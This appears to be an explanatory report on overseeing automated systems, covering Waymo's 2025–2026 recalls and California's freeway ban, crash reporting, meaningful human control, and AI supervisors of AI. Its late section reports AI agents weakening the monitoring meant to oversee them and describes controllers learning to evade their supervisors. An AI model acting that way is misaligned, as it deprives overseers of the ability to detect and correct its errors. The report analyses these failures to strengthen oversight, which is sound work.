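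Under the 1998 Agreement, governments still have to start their own legal procedures. A country that decides it can't adopt the global regulation must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, can order recalls, unlike the NTSB, which investigates crashes and makes recommendations. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the government almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include work zones and emergency responders, both of which Waymo had problems with this autumn.

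Governments are already proposing amendments to the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers from an October meeting in Sydney, where the European Commission proposed emergency recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain suggested considering requirements for cars that do not get the remote support they expect, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. It also found that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent and that the recorder rules omitted cases where somebody disables the driving system remotely.

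The drafting group expects intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo plans to have its 20,000 vehicles before the intermediate proposals are due. International rules can specify what evidence a company must produce, but they change too slowly to deal with a particular fault.

### School buses

Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 shows how regulators and companies correct faults after deployment. In November 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the school year began in August. Waymo updated its software that month, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem. A software recall is mainly a legal step in which a company formally tells NHTSA about a safety defect and how it will fix it, and the cars don't go to a garage.

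The update came about three months after the start of the school year, and the recall about a month later. Violations continued, including the one in January 2026 that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. Better bus detection alone would not have prevented that violation, because the car had sent the assistant the right question. A recall that covers only the software can leave a weakness elsewhere in the system, including among the staff who answer the cars' questions.

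### From closed ramps to a freeway ban

Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones lasted longer. In June 2026 the company recalled thousands of robotaxis after several drove past ramp-closure signs into these zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
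| 22 June | News outlets report the recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles |
| 17 September | Waymo updates its software, and a later recall covers cars with older versions |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more construction-zone incidents occur |
| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then pauses freeway rides nationwide |
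| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |
| 28 November | Waymo still has no final fix for closed lanes |

The June figure comes from Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). The autumn incidents and the November update come from AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, called Waymo's robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. A fourth had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo called its recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said nobody had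 reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes.

The two November recalls both cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 robotaxis (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo's filing lists 11 such entries, and the cars are staying off freeways until there is a fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other concerns cars that might stop at a police officer's hand signal but then enter the junction without permission (界面新闻, 2026, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车*).

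The response time depends on the starting date. The ban came 142 days after news of the June recall, and the first incidents happened before that. Counting from 1 October, Waymo took up to 36 days to release an update, California up to 41 days to impose the ban, and Waymo up to 49 days to file the recall. Even at February's rate of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 20 million miles in those 36 days, though mostly off freeways.

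For hand signals, the update came first, on 17 September, and Waymo filed the recall 63 days later. The recall therefore recorded a correction that many cars presumably already had. It is still useful because it creates a public record and makes the company account for every affected vehicle. But anyone who judged the fleet's safety by its open recalls in October would have missed the problem.

California's DMV narrowed the operational design domain of Waymo's cars, banning them from freeways but leaving them on city streets. This was the quickest way to remove the danger, because nobody had to understand the fault first. It was probably also easier to impose than a full suspension, because Waymo could keep operating in the city. A regulator can impose a partial ban like this only if its permits distinguish between types of road and if it hears about incidents that injure nobody.

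The DMV is a state agency, and state powers are in dispute. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley. Companies reasonably object to having to satisfy dozens of different rulebooks. But Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their authority, and the events of November support that position, since California acted eight days before Waymo filed its federal recalls.

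### What the 82% figure measures

Waymo also has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, Fortune reported in November.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing comparable human drivers. In earlier versions of this analysis, Waymo's researchers took the company's crash data from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. They estimated the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, gave more weight to the places where the robotaxis drove most, and raised the human rate to account for crashes not reported to police.

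Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes is open to challenge, but it could not explain a gap this large. Even if Waymo assumed that a third of human injury crashes go unreported and in fact none do, the reduction would still be 73%. A better objection is that Waymo did the analysis itself. Its cars have also driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

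The figure and the ban are compatible, because the crash count leaves out cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anyone or that delay an ambulance. The analysis also ends in June, before the autumn incidents. A low crash rate is a good reason to let the cars keep operating, but it does not show that they are safe around road workers at night, because driving near those workers makes up a tiny part of the 270 million miles.

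Federal crash reports have the same gap. Under NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash after learning that it killed someone, put someone in hospital, set off an airbag, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or required an automated car to be towed. Reports of less serious crashes are due on the 15th of the month after the company learns of them, so a company that learns of one on 1 June has until 15 July. NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because it would mean extra work for companies.

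Near-misses could provide earlier warning than crashes because they are much more common. The European Commission tested this idea on American driving recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is accurate enough to identify a fleet that is starting to follow too closely, but it would not have detected a car driving smoothly down an empty lane that road workers had closed.

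### Rules a machine can read

A regulator can also act earlier by publishing rules in a form that software can apply directly. Drone rules are the most developed example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides the controlled airspace around many airports into squares and gives each one a maximum height for automatic approval. A pilot enters the place, time and height of a flight in an app. Software checks the request against the map and any temporary restrictions, and usually approves it within seconds if it is below the limit. Air traffic staff set the limits once and then decide only the exceptions, such as requests to fly higher.

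An approval system doesn't physically stop a drone from taking off without permission. The Chinese manufacturer DJI used to block take-off in some restricted areas, but in January 2025 it replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

Roads are starting to get similar systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government require traffic authorities to provide their restrictions as digital data. Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a company a digital boundary, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. During the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, dispatchers had to phone Waymo to get a car moved.

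| Rule | How well can software apply it? |
|---|---|
| Fly below 200 feet in this square until 5 p.m. | Very well |
| Keep out of these streets until further notice | Very well, if somebody lifts the restriction afterwards |
| Drive at 20 mph here during school hours | Well, if the school's timetable is up to date |
| Keep out of this lane from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Well, if the data match the cones |
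| Stay stopped until the officer waves you on | Badly, because the car has to interpret a gesture and remember it |
| Slow down if conditions are dangerous | Badly, because somebody has to judge what is dangerous |

Place, time and speed are easy to express as numbers. A digital closure might have kept Waymo's cars out of some construction zones if the road crew had entered it correctly and updated it whenever they moved the cones. The cars would still need to follow the cones when they conflicted with the data, since workers may start early or finish late.

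Police gestures are much harder for self-driving cars to follow. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, applies to only some vehicles, and remains in force until the officer signals again. Waymo's recall concerned that last requirement. Police could carry a device that sends a digital stop signal, but the cars would need to verify the sender, or a stolen device could stop traffic across a city.

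The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that American states and towns write their own traffic laws, which often require judgement, and considers it impractical to regulate a separate software version for each jurisdiction. Publishing the numerical rules as data would reduce the problem, because cars could download a local speed limit without new software. The car and its manufacturer would still have to decide how to apply the rules that require judgement.

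### How much data should regulators get?

A regulator with a live feed from every car could have seen the cars entering closed lanes as it happened. But the cars' cameras also record people who never agreed to be recorded, and trip data show where passengers live and whom they visit. The Alliance adds that monitoring whether a driver is awake can involve biometric data, which some states protect by law.

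Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Alliance argues that a safety case reveals years of engineering work, and that assessors could be influenced by what they learned from a competitor. It also fears that lawyers will use a company's safety analysis against it in court, which could make companies less frank. SAFE, an American group concerned with energy and national security, warns that standardised access to data could help foreign governments with surveillance or reverse engineering. It wants regulators to collect only the data they need.

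Regulators may also lack the capacity to analyze the data. According to the Alliance, no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN rules call for. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but NHTSA's choices also suggest that capacity is limited. The agency has stopped collecting some reports of minor crashes, partly so that it can concentrate on serious ones. A live feed from thousands of cars would need automated analysis, which would produce false alarms, as runtime monitors do.

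The alternative is to rely on what companies report, but the company decides which events meet the reporting threshold, analyses its own failures and knows far more than the regulator about what it left out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed addition to the UN guidance would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but not necessarily correct anything. Correcting nothing is reasonable when a parked car is hit from behind, but after an incident involving a closed lane, the regulator needs to be able to check the manufacturer's reasoning.

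NHTSA also uses complaints and news reports, and in Austin the school district kept its own count of violations. These sources are valuable because the company doesn't control them, but they depend on a person or camera being there to see the car. That is more likely near a school bus, which has a driver and often a camera, than on an empty freeway at 3 a.m.

Consumer Reports proposes a middle course in which each crash report would show whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a system had failed and whether remote assistance was involved. Companies would also report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without them. None of this requires a live feed or reveals how the software works. The added workload should also be modest, since NHTSA estimates that its current reports take the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten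 full-time employees.

This proposal should also cover some events without a crash, such as entering a closed road, disobeying a police officer or blocking an emergency vehicle. These are easier to define than near-misses and rare enough that a small staff could read the reports. The company could keep the full recordings, but the regulator would have the right to demand them after an incident and to inspect a random sample of ordinary trips. The random checks are the only part of this arrangement that could reveal events the company failed to notice or chose not to report.

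## Do people still have control if they only set the limits?

A regulator who bans robotaxis from freeways controls thousands of cars without approving any individual maneuver. People oversee many fast systems this way, which is known as human-in-command. They set goals, limits and escalation rules, which tell the software when to stop and ask a person. Whether this counts as control affects how safe the system is and who should be held responsible for an accident.

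### The case for setting limits

In a hypothetical office block with 200 rooms, a controller adjusts each room's ventilation every five minutes, making 57,600 decisions a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 160 hours, or 20 people working eight-hour shifts. If the facilities manager instead sets limits for the air, and the controller refers one decision in a thousand to the manager, that leaves about 58 a day, and the manager can spend a minute on each.

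Setting limits also suits people better because the work is slower. The manager can consult a ventilation engineer and test a limit before using it. Once the limit is set, it applies day and night.

*We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar case for business software. Its author, an engineer, worked on a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance reviews. He wants people to write the rules and software to enforce them on every transaction, stopping to ask a person whenever the stakes are high. One reader objected that this puts governance inside the system being governed, like letting companies write and enforce their own laws. The author replied that people would still write the rules, which answers only half the objection. The system would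 still enforce those rules on itself, and that is a good reason to put enforcement in a separate component.

### Control in name only

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) makes the opposing case with the example of a chief executive who sets a strategy that an AI system carries out through thousands of small decisions nobody reviews. The executive remains formally in charge, but the small decisions determine what the strategy becomes. Similarly, the manager of the office block has asked for acceptable air at the lowest cost, but the controller determines whose room gets stuffy.

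According to the paper, a system is more likely to cause trouble by obeying people than by disobeying them. People leave many of their wishes unstated, and a system that pursues only the stated goal will sacrifice the rest. The paper also warns of drift, in which a series of individually defensible decisions leads to a result nobody intended. For example, a controller could slow the fans slightly each month because no one has complained, while always staying within its limit.

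This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it could apply to any large organisation. Ministers and executives have always depended on decisions they never see. But human staff usually understand some of what their superiors left unsaid and can object to a bad instruction, while software does this only if somebody has designed it to.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to tell real control from nominal control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some scholars that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. They argue that someone who presses a button whenever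 a light comes on may control nothing that matters, and that someone far from the action can be in control if two conditions hold.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It answered correctly until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it mislabelled as a wolf.

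The ventilation controller can fail in the same way. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so its concentration is a simple guide to how stuffy a room is. Suppose the manager sets a limit of 1,000 parts per million and tells the controller to save as much power as it can within that limit. On a weekday, 50 people work in one large room, each breathing out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. With 1,800 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, the level settles at about 920 parts per million, of which 420 comes from the outdoor air.

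On Saturday, two contractors varnish the floor. They breathe out so little carbon dioxide that the controller cuts the airflow to a tenth of its weekday rate and still keeps the level at about 620 parts per million. Varnish fumes can then build up to ten times the concentration they would reach at the weekday airflow. The controller has stayed well within the manager's limit, but the manager set that limit to keep the air safe to breathe. Carbon dioxide levels reflect how crowded the space is, which is usually a good guide to whether the air is safe, but they don't reflect varnish fumes.

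A fume sensor would help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow designers to change the surroundings so that the difficult case never arises, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. The building's equivalent would be a rule against varnishing floors until the manager has switched the fans to full power.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be too impaired to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

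In the office block, the designer knows that the sensor cannot detect fumes but assumes the manager will deal with them. The manager accepts responsibility for the air but believes the controller measures "air quality" in general. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, because the designer has the understanding while the manager accepts the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. Naming the manager in a contract would not close this gap. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that lets them act.

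A system can pass both tests and still be bad. For example, a landlord might knowingly keep the fans slow to save money and accept the blame. The landlord may then be fully in control of a building that gives its tenants headaches. People can also disagree about whose reasons the controller should track.

Kozlovski also argues that reasons often fail to settle what to do. On a hot afternoon, the grid operator offers to pay buildings that reduce their demand. Letting the carbon dioxide rise to 1,400 would make the rooms stuffier, earn some money and slightly ease the strain on the grid. Neither choice is clearly better, but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin wouldn't be justified. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to give each system a "moral operational design domain", a set of explicit boundaries on the reasons it considers, but observes that hard choices can still arise within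 those boundaries and leaves the solution to future research. An escalation rule would at least have a person make such choices and answer for them.

### When oversight makes a bad system look acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used in areas such as courts, policing and welfare. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do the job these policies give them. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

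Requiring overseers who cannot catch the errors gives legislators and the public false reassurance, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would accept on its own. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who use it. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

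Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Some algorithms violate people's rights and should be banned even if they are accurate.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion. Green mentions an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool, and suggests that people may do better if they make a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's advice. Courts and welfare offices also differ from machinery, because an engineer can measure whether a valve opened, while a judge has no such check on whether a sentence was fair.

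Green criticises oversight in which people judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. The criticism therefore supports moving people towards setting limits, provided that somebody examines the limits. On this view, a grid operator who installs a stop button would have to show in a simulator that engineers press it in time to prevent harm.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when the system fails.

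One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged at the start of the accident. American news coverage of the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, also focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on that aircraft.

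The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case, and Elish wrote about it while the operator still faced possible charges. By 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had made her attention the main safeguard, and only she received a criminal penalty.

Elish accepts that operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had found the fault before the story became public. Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame.

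Some experiments suggest that a stop button can move blame towards the person beside it, whether or not that person could have used it in time. In a study described in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed drivers most, even though they recognised that automation had made the drivers less able to avoid the crash. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes surveys in Norway about surgical robots, X-ray software and financial programs. People blamed the human more, and the manufacturer or hospital less, if the system had a manual mode, although the manufacturer or hospital still received the larger share.

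Other results point the other way. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame followed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 mock jurors in the United States divided the fault in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, so they had to reassign that share. Some of it moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the cases involved a vehicle or a building, but the results suggest that blame removed from a machine does not automatically move to the company that deployed it.

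Whether overseers feel responsible also matters, because tracing requires somebody to accept responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI aid ruled out unsafe actions, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. Those left with one made better and faster decisions than the others, but felt less responsible for an unavoidable crash in the last emergency. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but their decisions were no more accurate.

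Removing the choice therefore improved safety in this experiment, mainly because the aid was right in all nine emergencies that had a solution. The person approving its only option added nothing and rightly felt less responsible. If an aid is that reliable in real use, the people who tested and installed it should be responsible for its decisions. Otherwise, the overseer needs a workable alternative and enough information to choose it.

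### Can AI supervise AI?

A company can also have a second AI system read the first one's plans and logs and block or report anything that looks wrong. Unlike a runtime monitor with fixed rules, a language model could use the varnishing job in the building's calendar as a reason to flag the slowing fans. It could also examine all 57,600 daily decisions without the boredom that would distract a human reviewer. Language models often take a second or more to respond, which is fast enough for ventilation but far too slow for a grid controller that issues a command every 20 milliseconds.

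Speed and coverage are of little use if the supervisor raises too many false alarms. In the 2026 household tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro caught 99% of unsafe actions but also flagged 23% of safe ones. If a supervisor in the office block did as well, and one decision in a thousand was unsafe, it would catch about 57 of the 58 unsafe decisions each day and raise more than 13,000 false alarms. The manager could not read them all, but the building could respond to each by running the fans faster for five minutes, which would only use more electricity. Newer models may do better, and ventilation is a different task, so a company would need to measure both rates in its own building.

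The supervisor may also share the controller's mistakes. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, points out that the two are often the same model with different instructions, or models from the same laboratory. In a review of 130 studies, Amin and colleagues likewise warn that AI evaluators can share unjustified confidence.

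Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors a year. A supervisor that misses 5% of them independently lets five through. If it misreads half of those situations in the same way as the controller, it lets at least 50 through. A general test of the supervisor might not reveal this, because the errors the supervisor most needs to catch are those a similar model has already made. In the household tests, GPT-5 mini completed slightly fewer tasks safely when it checked its own plans, which hints at the problem in its most extreme form, a model supervising itself. As with spare sensors, a different model helps only if it fails differently, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

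Somebody also has to check the supervisor. If a third model does this, it needs checking as well, so the chain has to end with something people can verify without AI, such as a minimum fan speed or a trusted backup controller. People can also test the supervisor by planting errors. If the supervisor catches all 300 randomly chosen errors, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such errors. The test gives little evidence about errors nobody thought to plant. The Futurium post compares AI supervision to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid for their ratings. Somebody other than the supplier should therefore plant the errors.

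The controller might also interfere with its supervisor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. A controller should therefore have no permission to change its supervisor's settings, logs or data.

A controller can also interfere with its supervisor without any access to it, if engineers retrain the controller to avoid alarms. It may then learn to avoid danger, or only the dangers that the supervisor detects. The Futurium post predicts that controllers will increasingly do the latter, until the dashboards look better while the system gets worse. It offers no measurements, and the outcome is not inevitable, because engineers can keep some checks out of training and compare their results with the alarms. If alarms fall but these checks find as many problems as before, the controller has probably learned to evade its supervisor.

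### Automate, slow down or forbid

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what to do.

| Position | Main attraction | Main cost | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate the oversight | It keeps up with fast systems | Failures may go unseen by anyone | The supervisor catches errors the controller really makes, with few false alarms, in tests run by outsiders |
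| Keep human approval and slow the system down | A person can consider unusual circumstances | Delay, which can also cause harm | In realistic trials, approvers catch serious errors, and the process can safely wait |
| Forbid the use | It prevents harm that neither people nor software can reliably stop | People lose the benefits | Both kinds of oversight fail in trials and the possible harm is severe, or the use would violate rights even if it worked |

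Green's framework helps to choose whether people or an algorithm should make a decision, based on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm with good test results can make most routine decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision with people unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

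The Futurium post argues that slowing down is unrealistic because a company that waits for human approval will lose to competitors that don't. This competition seriously hinders voluntary restraint, but a regulator can remove much of the pressure by imposing the same delay on everyone, as stock exchanges do when they all halt trading together. It is harder to keep approval from becoming a formality. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* suggests requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to practise working without it regularly. An employer who cannot spare the time for that practice probably cannot rely on human approval.

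Banning a use can also harm people. If robotaxis cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, a complete ban would leave more people hurt. A ban is easier to defend when a safer alternative exists, or when it covers only the conditions in which oversight fails, as California's freeway ban did. The regulator should also state what evidence would lead it to lift the ban. Otherwise, a company has little reason to improve its oversight, and the regulator may keep the ban long after the danger has gone.

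All three positions could apply in the same office block. The controller could run the fans within fixed limits while a second system watches for unusual events. The manager could decide whether to accept the grid operator's payment on a hot afternoon, since that decision can wait a few minutes. If the ground floor had a chemistry laboratory, the owner could keep its fume cupboards off the AI system until somebody had shown that the controller and the second system could both recognise a dangerous leak.
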